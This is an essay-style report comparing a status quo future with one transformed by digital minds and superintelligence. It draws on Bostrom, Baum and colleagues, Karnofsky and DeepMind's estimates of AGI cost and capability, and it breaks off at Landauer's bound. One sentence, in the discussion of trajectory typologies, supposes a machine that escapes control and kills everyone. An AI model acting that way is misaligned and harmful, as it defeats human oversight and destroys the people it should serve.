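# Will the future resemble the present, or will superintelligent machines transform it?

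## The two pictures of the future, and the terms needed to compare them

For most of history the long-run future of humanity was a subject for theologians. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists now study it too, and since the mid-twentieth century much of their discussion has been about machines. In 1950 Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were writing about what generally intelligent machines might do to society. The question is whether human life will stay within the range that people know from history and their own experience, or whether machines far more capable than people will change it at least as deeply as farming and industry did. The question has also become practical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes human-level machines as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

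In one picture of the world 200 or 2,000 years from now, people still live for 70 to 90 years. They grow up in families, train for a job, work for perhaps forty years and grow old. Their numbers are close to what demographers already expect. UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), a summary of the United Nations population forecasts, puts the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. States, courts, markets and schools still exist, though borders have moved. Wars happen and some nations collapse, as they have for thousands of years. In *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter for a reference work on the philosophy of technology, the philosopher Bostrom calls this the static view, in which the basic features of life and human nature stay the same even as politics, culture and gadgets change.

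In the other picture, machines do most of the thinking. Software runs the research, manages the firms and designs the next machines. The number of minds at work depends on how many chips and how much electricity the economy can supply, and hardly at all on how many children people have. Humans may be rich and idle in such a world, or marginal, or gone. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay by a writer who expects no revolution from AI in the next few years, gives a numerical example. Ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and double their number every year, reaching about 10 million in 2065. Better materials and fusion power then cut the doubling time to six months, so there are about ten trillion robots by 2075, alongside an equal number of software minds working on science. The writer offers this as an illustration. The growth follows from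 compounding if each robot can make another robot and that robot's share of the equipment without supplies from Earth, which no existing robot can do.

In a *status quo future*, the basic features of human life stay broadly as they are now. A *transformed future* differs from the present, for better or worse, at least as deeply as farming societies differed from bands of hunter-gatherers, or industrial societies from farming ones.

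### How much change counts

The comparison with farming and industry is familiar from AI policy. In 2016 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy used it to define "transformative AI" as AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, a system could qualify even if it lacked many human abilities, but not if nobody used it, however capable it was. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met the phrase misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

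Participants in a 2013 forum argument disagreed about what counts as fundamental change. *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* contrasts a century that permanently alters daily life with one that later historians find unremarkable. Its author held that the human experience has not fundamentally changed since the Roman Empire. A commenter replied that there are now about 20 times as many people, with about 20 times the output per head and so some 400 times the wealth, that life expectancy is about three times as long, and that most people work in occupations that were rare or unknown in Rome. If none of that counts as fundamental, the commenter asked, why would smarter people or smarter machines count, since smarter people would still eat and talk? Another participant tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the grief of a parent who loses a child is probably what it was in antiquity,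 but far fewer parents now go through it.

The choice of which features to compare can decide the answer before any evidence about machines is considered, so it should be stated openly. This report counts the industrial revolution as a transformation by definition, so the relevant features are those it changed: how many people there are, how long they live, how much they produce, and what they do all day. A future could therefore count as transformed even if love and grief remained as they are now.

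The term "status quo" is similarly loose. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, note that it could mean continuity in the state of civilisation, in the trends that change the state, or in the trends that change those trends (mathematically, the level, its first derivative and its second). These readings hardly differ over a decade, but they differ greatly over two centuries. An economy that keeps growing at 3 percent a year is about 370 times larger after 200 years, so continuing the trend means radically changing the state. Baum and his co-authors restrict the term to futures whose important features today's observers would still broadly recognise, with no radical change in the state or in its underlying trends. The definition above is also based on the state.

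### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues put the level at the human median. They add that the first such system will be well above the median at many tasks, because current systems already are. Current systems fall short of human-level AI because they lack generality.

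A *superintelligence* is a machine system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fall far short of this because their abilities are too narrow. Genewein and colleagues use groups as the standard because one AI system can run as millions of interacting instances, which makes it hard to distinguish an individual from a group. Most people would set a lower standard and call a machine superintelligent if it beat the best individual at everything.

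They propose comparing a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. Such a group is roughly an entire research field or a large corporation. By this standard, a superintelligence reliably does better than the experts would, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For example, 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of skilled work, and the superintelligence would beat their result within one year.

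The imagined experts have only the technology and books of 2010. Without this limit, the human standard would keep rising as tools improved, and in the extreme case a large enough group could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. The report also considers a stricter test, which counts a system as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. It sets this test aside, partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results they find useful.

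Nobody can run the human half of this test, so it can serve as a reference point in arguments but not as a benchmark. The bar is also very high. A system that reached expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between the two definitions. More importantly, human-level AI might transform the future without superintelligence if it is cheap and numerous. But it may also turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet.

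### What a digital mind can do that a worker cannot

A *digital mind* is a thinking system that runs as software, so its operator can copy it, pause it and speed it up. The term covers trained programs, like today's language models, if they come to think well enough. It would also cover an *upload*, a human mind moved to a computer. To make one, machines would scan a preserved brain in thin slices, software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run the network. Some writers use "digital mind" more narrowly, for software that has subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, uses it that way. Most participants favoured the view that such minds are possible in principle, though some doubted whether experience can do without a biological body. The definition here leaves open whether the software has experiences,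 because it could design a better engine either way.

The important differences between a digital mind and a human worker arise because the digital mind can be completely described by data, namely its code and memory.

A new human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and starts with none of what the previous expert knew. Copying a large piece of software takes minutes or hours, and the copy starts with every skill and memory the original had at that moment. An employer therefore pays for the training once, and the supply of that skilled labour can then grow as fast as the supply of computers to run it. The operator can also store a backup, halt a copy when there is no work, and restart it a year later with nothing lost.

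A program can also be sped up by running it on a faster computer, while nobody can make a brain run ten times faster. Bostrom gives the example of an upload that lives through a year of subjective time in one hour. At that rate, about 8,800 to 1, a ten-year research project that needed only thought would take ten hours, though most projects need a good deal besides thought. Extra computing power can also let a program follow many lines of reasoning in parallel, with diminishing returns.

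The third difference is how experience is shared. What a surgeon learns from a difficult operation reaches other surgeons through papers, lectures and years of practice, and much of it is lost on the way. Digital minds can store a full record of what they saw and did for others to replay. If they are instances of the same model, they can also pool the learning itself by averaging the small numerical adjustments each has made to its own network. But Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions does not always contain what a learner needs to act well, since it may not reveal which action caused the result.

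Finally, a program can move to any computer that is powerful enough, perhaps even while running, whereas a person keeps one brain for life and dies with it. The program therefore need not wear out with its machine, and each new generation of chips improves it without retraining. Better hardware also improves input and memory. Today's language models take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet.

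These advantages combine. Suppose a firm owns software that works like one excellent engineer, and acquires a thousand times the computing power. It can run a thousand such engineers, or roughly a hundred at ten times the speed, and switch between the two whenever it likes. Better computers also give human engineers better tools, but don't make the engineers themselves think faster. The gap therefore widens as hardware improves, which is why digital minds differ from human workers in kind. Even a digital mind of ordinary human ability has all these advantages as soon as it is built.

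Digital systems also have drawbacks. Analogue computation, which is closer to what brains do, may in principle be more energy-efficient, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. Neil Lawrence, whose argument the DeepMind report takes up, sees an advantage in how slowly people communicate. He argues that people have to form deep models of the world and of each other because they can say so little per second, while a machine that communicates faster may never need to. Training on human text seems to pass some of those models on to machines, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough. A thousand copies of one mind would also share the same blind spots, which arguably makes them a weaker research group than a thousand different people of equal talent.

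The number of digital minds a computer could run depends almost entirely on how much computation a mind needs, which nobody knows. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers several benchmarks. One is the computation needed for Llama-2 7B, a small language model with seven billion parameters, to process 100 tokens (word fragments) per second. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 1.4 trillion operations per second, so a machine that performs a thousand trillion could run about 700 such systems if arithmetic were the only limit. This benchmark is generous. The paper acknowledges that current models are not minds in any strong sense, and the figure is meaningful only if better software could turn a system of that size into a mind. If a mind needs a thousand times more computation than this, the same machine could not run even one.

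### A billion-dollar job for under a thousand dollars

Whether the properties of digital minds matter outside the laboratory depends on cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast the cost of a fixed AI workload falls, where "fixed" means the same job done at the same quality. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Better algorithms, on a cautious estimate, cut the computation a trained model needs for a given job about threefold a year. Together, these trends reduce the cost about 4.5-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, a job that now costs *C* will cost *C*/4^t after *t* years.

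The table applies this to a job that costs $1 billion today. The right-hand column, which is not from the report, assumes for comparison that costs only halve each year.

| Years from now | Cost falls fourfold a year | Cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million | $250 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million | $62.5 million |
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,300 | $3.9 million |
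| 10 | $954 | $977,000 |

A cost that falls fourfold each year falls by a factor of a little over a million in ten years (4^10 = 1,048,576), so the final figure is just under $1,000. Even in the column with the slower decline, a project that only the largest companies could afford becomes affordable for a small firm.

One reason to doubt the factor of 4 is that most of it comes from the algorithmic trend for running models, which does not yet cover a full decade. The hardware trend has a long record. Prices have fallen faster than fourfold a year since 2023. The report cites one estimate of five- to tenfold a year for reaching a fixed test score, and another of thirteenfold on average. But prices also reflect competition between suppliers, so they overstate the fall in the underlying cost. If the fourfold annual decline stopped after five years, the billion-dollar job would cost about $977,000.

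The cost per job can also fall while total bills rise. Better models may need much more computation, and users may insist on them. In cyber-defence, for instance, cheap AI lets attackers do more, which forces defenders to do more as well. Companies may put much of the new computing power into AI research and leave less for customers. The calculation is still informative because it assumes little and doesn't require machines to become more capable. If they stayed as capable as the best are now, work they can do today only at enormous expense would become a routine purchase. The report calls this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with what cheap mechanical power did to physical work.

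### Two ways to sort the long run

"Status quo" and "transformed" are the two ends of a comparison, but the long-run future could also take other forms. Two typologies are in common use.

Bostrom (2009) distinguishes four families of scenarios in *The Future of Humanity*, a longer essay with the same title as the reference chapter. In *extinction*, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, never dying out or escaping the cycle. In a *plateau*, technological development comes to a lasting halt, either near its current level or after further growth that doesn't fundamentally change the human condition. In *posthumanity*, development does change the human condition fundamentally, either gradually or abruptly.

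Baum and colleagues, fourteen researchers from several fields, also have four classes, which they call trajectories:

- *Status quo*: civilisation persists into the distant future in a state broadly similar to the present one.
- *Catastrophe*: one or more events do civilisation significant harm. This takes in extinction, but also survival without industry, or without industry and farming, and possible recovery from either.
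- *Technological transformation*: radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The candidates they discuss are artificial intelligence, biotechnology and manufacturing with atomic precision.
- *Astronomical*: civilisation spreads beyond Earth into the reachable parts of the cosmos.

The lists broadly match. Bostrom's plateau corresponds roughly to the status quo trajectory, and his extinction and recurrent collapse both fall under catastrophe. Baum and his co-authors give space settlement its own class because it allows civilisation to grow far larger and to outlive the Earth. They note that their classes overlap. A machine that gets out of control and kills everyone belongs to both technological transformation and catastrophe, so the probabilities assigned to the four classes need not add up to one.

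The future may also fit neither picture. A nuclear war or a pandemic could end the present condition without AI, so evidence that the present cannot last is not by itself evidence that superintelligent machines will replace it.

The typologies also differ over who has to survive. Baum and colleagues count as human civilisation any civilisation that traces back to the people alive now, including one led by machines that those people or their descendants built. By that definition, a world of digital minds with no living humans would be a continuation of human civilisation. Many people would call it extinction, even if they agreed with Baum and colleagues on every fact about what happened.

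Bostrom's fourth family needs a threshold, and he supplies one. A *posthuman condition* is a condition with at least one of these features:

- a population of more than one trillion persons;
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years;
- a large share of people whose cognitive abilities exceed the highest found in any human today by over two standard deviations;
- almost full control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses take in;
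- human psychological suffering as a rare occurrence;
- any change of comparable magnitude or depth.

He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary, but it is much stricter than "transformed", as his population figures help show. About 5 million people were alive when farming began some 10,000 years ago, and about 200 million in the year 1, a fortyfold increase. Another fortyfold increase, from today's 8.2 billion, would give about 330 billion people. That would be a transformed world by any standard, but its population would be only a third of the list's threshold of a trillion. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion, about one percent of that threshold.

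Nothing on the list requires anyone to alter human biology. Bostrom observes that uploads alone would probably satisfy it, since they could multiply quickly, would not have to age and could live in whatever surroundings they chose. The population criterion, however, counts *persons*. If digital minds are persons, building enough computers could meet it within a few years of the first digital mind. Otherwise, even a solar system full of thinking machines would not raise the population figure, and the case for calling the result posthuman would have to rest on the last item.

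### Transformed does not mean better

Only one item on that list, the near disappearance of suffering, is good more or less by definition. Bostrom calls the growth of technological capability "technological development" rather than "progress" because he thinks more capability need not make things go better, even if it usually has so far. The record is mixed. Farming is the standard example of a transformation, and a commenter on *New vs. Business-as-Usual Future* recalled that it often reduced people's height and lifespan while multiplying their numbers.

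Future cases could be much worse than that. Baum and colleagues count an experience as negative when, other things being equal, the person would rather be unconscious than have it. They think that human experience in total is now clearly positive and would stay so in most status quo futures, because people adapt to hardship. With powerful technology, this is no longer assured. A small group might use it to enslave everyone else, or a machine built to make people happy might make them unhappy because its designers failed to explain human psychology to it. An upload might also live through thousands of years within a few calendar years, which would be a great gain if its life is good and a horror if it is not.

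How attractive a future is has no direct bearing on how likely it is. But hope and fear affect how hard people work to bring a future about or prevent it, and a forecast should take that effect into account.

### Possible, ever, and when

Three claims about a transformed future tend to run together in argument. One is that it is possible: the laws of nature and of logic permit the machines that would bring it about. Another is that it will happen at some time. A third is that it will happen by a given date. Each is stronger than the one before, so a consistent person's probabilities can only fall along the way:

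P(by a given date) ≤ P(ever) ≤ P(possible).

An invented example shows how far the probability can fall between "possible", "ever" and "before 2035". Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that superintelligence is possible, and thinks that if it is possible, there is an 80 percent chance that someone will eventually build it. The probability that it is ever built is then 76 percent. If they also think there is a 10 percent chance that it arrives before 2035, given that it ever arrives, their probability for 2035 is 7.6 percent. This person can consistently tell a sceptic that superintelligence will probably be built and tell an enthusiast that it almost certainly won't be built in the next decade.

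Different evidence bears on each claim. Physics and the theory of computation help establish whether superintelligence is possible. Whether it ever arrives depends on whether research continues, what people want, and what could permanently stop them. Estimates of when it will arrive depend on trends in cost, investment and performance, which are of little use for predicting as far ahead as the year 2500. Bostrom asks people who doubt that a technology will arrive to consider whether they doubt that it is ultimately feasible or only that it will come soon, since someone who doubts it will arrive within 50 years may not doubt it will arrive within 200 or 10,000. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they conclude that a machine is on its way because nothing in physics forbids it.

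The distinction also affects what we can conclude from a failed forecast. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the twentieth century. No one did, which counts against his sense of timing but is almost no evidence that such a machine is impossible. A long series of such misses would be some evidence that the task is harder than it looks.

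People who expect a "singularity", an abrupt passage into a posthuman condition, usually expect it within a few decades, but Bostrom points out that "sudden" and "soon" are logically independent. Two well-known advocates differ on how sudden the change would be. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come around 2045, through steady acceleration across many technologies, with no overnight break.

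## Whether the present condition could last indefinitely

The case for a transformed future can begin with the claim that the present condition cannot last, which requires no assumptions about machines. Bostrom defends this claim against the view that the future will resemble the present.

### Stopping now or stopping later

If the basic features of human life never change again, then they took their final form within the last few generations, during the fastest change on record. Bostrom finds that coincidence hard to believe. He quotes the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who judges that the past six generations went through the most rapid and profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. If the age of the Earth were compressed into one year, farming would have begun a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago.

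For the present condition to last indefinitely, several long trends would also all have to stop. Writing in the 2000s, Bostrom calculated that if growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world economy would be seven times larger by 2050 and almost fifty times larger by 2100. Medical progress would have to stall before people could control ageing. People who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. Efforts to develop machine intelligence and drugs that reshape mood and personality would also have to fail.

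Rapid change is weaker evidence against a halt than it looks. Many quantities grow along an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. On the standard version, the logistic curve, growth is fastest when the quantity has reached half its final value. People living at that point would see record change even though the quantity could only double again. Smil's *Growth* contains many curves that level off, and according to a review in The New Atlantis, he warns in it that nobody knows which kind of curve they are on until the growth is over. Today's rapid change is therefore evidence against a halt this decade, but much weaker evidence against a halt in a century or two.

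Bostrom's plateau could also begin after technology has advanced much further. That would not require a coincidence, but something would still have to stop progress. Bostrom considers physical impossibility, technical difficulty and deliberate restraint, and doubts that any of them would hold permanently. A high plateau might not preserve the status quo anyway. A world of thirty billion people who lived to 200 would not be posthuman, but it would differ from ours about as much as ours differs from that of medieval farmers.

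### The argument from time

Bostrom's more general point is that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within a narrow range throughout. Suppose the chance of leaving that range in any given year is *p*, provided it has not happened already. Then

P(still inside after *n* years) = (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If the chance *p* of leaving the present condition, whether through transformation, extinction or lasting collapse, is 0.1 percent each year, the chance of still being in it after 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. After 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000.

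Nobody has measured *p*, and the figure of 0.1 percent is only an illustration, but history gives a rough range. If we count farming and industry as the great transitions, our species has gone through two in about 200,000 years, a rate of 0.001 percent a year. Counting only the last 10,000 years raises the rate to 0.02 percent. The present condition has a 90 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years at the lower rate, and about a 14 percent chance at the higher one. The hunter-gatherer way of life lasted for most of those 200,000 years, so long periods of very little change are possible. But hunter-gatherers had no laboratories or nuclear weapons, which is a reason to expect a higher rate now.

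The argument also depends on how *p* changes over time. If the yearly chances are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the probability of never leaving is the infinite product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… If no single year makes departure certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite, which requires the yearly chances to shrink fast enough. Statisticians meet the same condition when they study lifetimes. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that if the total accumulated hazard is finite, a share of the population, called the cure fraction, never experiences the event.

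The table compares three invented patterns, all of which start at about 0.1 percent a year.

| Yearly chance of leaving in year *n* | Still inside after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/(1,000 + *n*) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1,000/(1,000 + *n*)² | 61% | 40% | 37% | 37% |

In the middle row, the yearly chance of change halves in the first thousand years and keeps falling, but the sum of the yearly chances still grows without limit, so the present condition is certain to end eventually. In the bottom row, the yearly chance falls to a quarter of its initial value over the same period and the sum approaches 1, which leaves a 37 percent probability that the present condition lasts forever. It would be very hard to distinguish the two patterns using a century or two of evidence.

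Uncertainty about *p* can have the same effect. Someone who assigns a 5 percent probability to a world order that nothing can ever end must assign at least 5 percent to permanent stasis, however unstable they think every other arrangement would be.

### What could make the chances shrink

Bostrom's candidate is a very stable political system that has far greater powers of surveillance and population control than any government today, and uses them to keep things as they are. To make the sum finite, such a regime would have to block every innovation that leads out of the present range, prevent catastrophes, and become steadily better at both.

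*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) uses data stored on hard drives to show how hard it is for something to last indefinitely. Each drive has an even chance of failing in any year. The owner adds one drive a year and replaces the failed ones, so that year *n* begins with *n* copies. If the drives fail independently, the data have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But a constant yearly chance, however small, of losing every copy at once, for example to a giant comet, reduces this to zero. A civilisation confined to one planet faces many dangers of this kind, and a world government adds another, since its failure would affect everyone.

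In the basic model of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), the risk of a man-made existential catastrophe depends on the level of technology and is above zero at every level. If development freezes, the risk stays where it is, and catastrophe becomes certain in the end. Society can survive in the long run only if advancing technology eventually drives the risk toward zero quickly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

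This result depends on the assumption that no level of technology is perfectly safe, and "in the end" can mean a very long time. For natural causes of extinction, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting some 600,000 years. A regime might also build asteroid defences and abolish nuclear weapons before stopping development. Still, the model makes the static view harder to hold, because the most likely way to reduce the risk is through further technology and the wealth to pay for safety, and both tend to end the present condition.

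The regime may not count as the status quo either. Bostrom suspects that surveillance or mind control thorough enough to stop all change everywhere would fundamentally alter the human condition. People who write about the long run often imagine an extremely durable civilisation as a digital one. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a possible end state that is highly stable, spread across the galaxy and made of software. Backup copies around many stars come much closer to Eubanks's independent hard drives than people on one planet do, so a transformed civilisation could meet the terms of the mathematical exception more easily than ours could.

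### Falling and rebuilding

Civilisation could also stay within the same broad range by repeatedly collapsing and recovering. Past collapses were local, and other societies carried on. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, whose account Bostrom summarises, attributes such collapses to diminishing returns. Societies respond to shortages with more bureaucracy, infrastructure and armies, until the extra complexity uses more resources than it provides.

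An endless worldwide cycle of collapse and recovery would need a cause that brought down every advanced civilisation, including those that had studied the earlier collapses, without ever killing everyone. Any chance of the cycle ending would also add up over time. If each cycle had a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a posthuman condition, the chance that the pattern would still be continuing would be 12 percent after 20 cycles and about 0.5 percent after 50. But if each cycle lasted 2,000 years, 50 cycles would take 100,000 years, so recurrent collapse could continue for a very long time without being permanent.

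Researchers disagree about how easily survivors of a collapse could rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people survive but that makes recovery permanently impossible. Baum and colleagues are less sure. Survivors would inherit crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years, as well as libraries, but they would also inherit damaged soils and largely depleted reserves of accessible phosphorus, a crucial fertiliser. The climate might matter even more. People with roughly modern mental abilities lived through three warm periods in the last 300,000 years and developed farming in only one, perhaps because its climate was unusually stable. Baum and colleagues say three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they make it less safe to assume that industry would return.

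### Why today's growth must end

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* assumes that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size (1.02^8,200).

To count the atoms in the galaxy, he takes a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, and divides by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so the result, about 5 × 10^69, is an overestimate. The future economy would therefore need to produce about six times as much as today's entire world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Nobody could bring in matter from other galaxies within 8,200 years, a shorter time than people have been farming, because even light takes much longer than that to reach us from them.

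Limits on energy are closer. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates on his blog Do the Math that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold a century, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

Some readers objected that economic growth need not use more matter or energy, because people can come to value the same atoms more. Karnofsky considers this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is that good. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, 2 percent growth would overtake their total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still. He admits that this does not prove such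 growth impossible. But an economy like that would no longer consist of human beings with human pleasures, so anyone who defends 2 percent growth forever is no longer defending a future that resembles the present.

The arithmetic doesn't show how today's growth will end. Growth could fade gradually. If the 2 percent rate fell by a hundredth of its value each year, the economy would level off at about seven times its present size, far below the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. A catastrophe could also cut growth short, or growth could speed up and reach the limit sooner. Karnofsky estimates that growth could last at most about 250 years if the economy doubled every year, and 20 years if it doubled every month. He doubts that a gradual slowdown is the most likely course, because growth has accelerated over the long run, but the atomic limit is not evidence for his view.

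The same calculation weakens part of Bostrom's case. He objects that the static view requires a long-established growth trend to break. That trend has to break at some point anyway, though a break right now is still improbable.

### The slow-growth reply

The philosopher Magnus Vinding accepts that economic growth must end and thinks the slowdown may already have begun. In *The future of growth* (2017), he points out that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s but by only about 3 percent half a century later, after doubling three times. Earlier in history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had brought faster growth. He thinks there is a "non-trivial" probability that humanity's fastest growth is already in the past.

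In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding writes that most long-range economic projections show growth declining, and that several studies find new ideas are getting harder to find. Many machines also have little room left to become more efficient. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90 percent of their energy into useful work, so no invention can make them ten times more efficient.

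Falling fertility can explain the slowdown. According to Open Philanthropy, for most of history more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in richer societies began to have fewer children as output rose. This broke the feedback loop, and since about 1900 growth has stayed roughly constant instead of accelerating. If world population peaks in the 2080s, as the United Nations projects, the supply of new researchers may eventually shrink too, unless machines take over some of their work.

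Slow growth is thus a serious possibility, and Vinding is right that people who expect an explosion carry a burden of proof. But some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2021 that growth in the computing power behind the largest AI training runs did not appear to have continued after 2018, but developers have since trained far larger models. Forecasters have also wrongly expected stagnation before, as many did for the American economy at the end of the Second World War. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, found the forecasts of that period uniformly too pessimistic. Vinding himself allows that the present decline could be temporary, with much faster growth to follow.

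Whether a rich, slowly growing world counts as a status quo future depends on where growth stops. At 1 percent a year, output per head would be about seven times higher after 200 years. By the figures Bostrom gives, it rose nearly tenfold during the twentieth century, when much of the world moved from farms to cities. If growth ended after those 200 years, with about ten billion people who still lived for 80 or 90 years and went to work each morning, most people today would recognise the result as a richer version of their own world, and it would be fair to call it a status quo future. If growth continued at only half a percent a year for 1,000 years, output per head would be almost 150 times higher, and it is difficult to see how daily life could stay the same.

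The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* casts doubt on a growth explosion but still predicts a radically different future. It argues that the world does not have enough of the kinds of resources it uses today to produce thirty times as much, so even ordinary growth would require profound changes. An economy grows to thirty times its size in about 115 years at 3 percent a year and in about 340 years at 1 percent, so slower growth would postpone the changes by a couple of centuries. Avoiding them altogether would require output to level off at a fairly low level and stay there, and a case for such a plateau would have to explain what would maintain it.

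### A conclusion without a date

Baum and colleagues conclude that status quo trajectories are unlikely to persist into the distant future. Their firmest reason is that the Sun is growing hotter and larger, and will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Any civilisation that survives this must have left the Earth, and so will no longer be in its present condition. They also cite the Earth's past mass extinctions, the changes that farming and industry brought, and the speed of technological change today, which makes them think a major transformation is likely "relatively soon".

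They add that they may be underestimating the status quo, because civilisation could be more resilient than it looks and radical technologies could prove hard to achieve. But they also suspect that people tend to overrate the durability of the arrangements they live in. Only the astronomical reason is close to certain, and it has no bearing on the next million years. The rest is their judgement, to which they attach no probability, and several of them work at institutes that study catastrophic risk.

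People who expect drastic change from AI often begin with a long view. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a million years from now the world will not look like 2025, because humanity will have either destroyed itself or spread into space, and that the only question is when. This is plausible over a million years but gives almost no guidance about a human lifetime. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that readers commonly told him to call back in a few thousand years. If the present condition had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, it would be almost certain to end within 10,000 years but would still have a 90 percent chance of lasting the next hundred. It could also end without anyone ever building a superintelligence, for example through a cure for ageing.

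## What the laws of physics allow a thinking machine to do

The case that superintelligence is possible usually starts from physics. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, held that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised in ways" that perform more advanced computations than the particles in human brains do. The argument behind this has three steps:

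1. Human brains are physical systems, and they think.
2. No known law of physics makes the human brain the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking.
3. So, as far as anyone knows, physics does not exclude a better arrangement.

The human brain shows that ordinary matter can think. But evolution built it under restrictions that engineers don't have to accept. A brain must fit through a birth canal, run on food, grow from a single cell and keep its owner alive at every stage. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible thinking device also met all those conditions.

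The conclusion is modest on its own, because "better" could mean one percent better, whereas superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of experts. But a firm of 30,000 experts is also an arrangement of matter, and it already outperforms any single brain. If a machine can do what one brain does, physics seems to permit 30,000 such machines, and faster ones. Getting from one brain to a large organisation then depends on energy, speed and space, all of which physics limits.

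### Thinking as information processing

The argument has an unstated premise that intelligence is information processing. On this view, a system's intelligence depends on the pattern of its operations, not on the material that carries them out. Without this premise, a machine could perform more advanced computations than a brain and still not think better.

Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, reject the first step of this argument. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program only manipulates symbols and does not produce understanding, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. But he considered the brain a biological machine and accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers could think, so his objection applies to digital programs, not to the claim about particles. His objection is also about understanding, while superintelligence is defined only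 by performance.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, made an objection that does bear on performance. He argued that expert skill grows out of having a body and a life among other people, and that nobody can write it down as rules. This was a strong argument against the rule-based programs of his time, but it is weaker against systems that learn from examples. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from results in logic that brains use a physical process no computer can imitate. Even if he is right, his objection would not apply to a machine built to use the same process.

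The premise remains unproven. But computers now do many things that once seemed to require understanding, so it has become hard to reject the premise entirely as a claim about performance.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The 2014 article also says that there are no fundamental limits to what AI can achieve. Read literally, that is wrong, because physics limits the energy, speed, memory and size of every computer.

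In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

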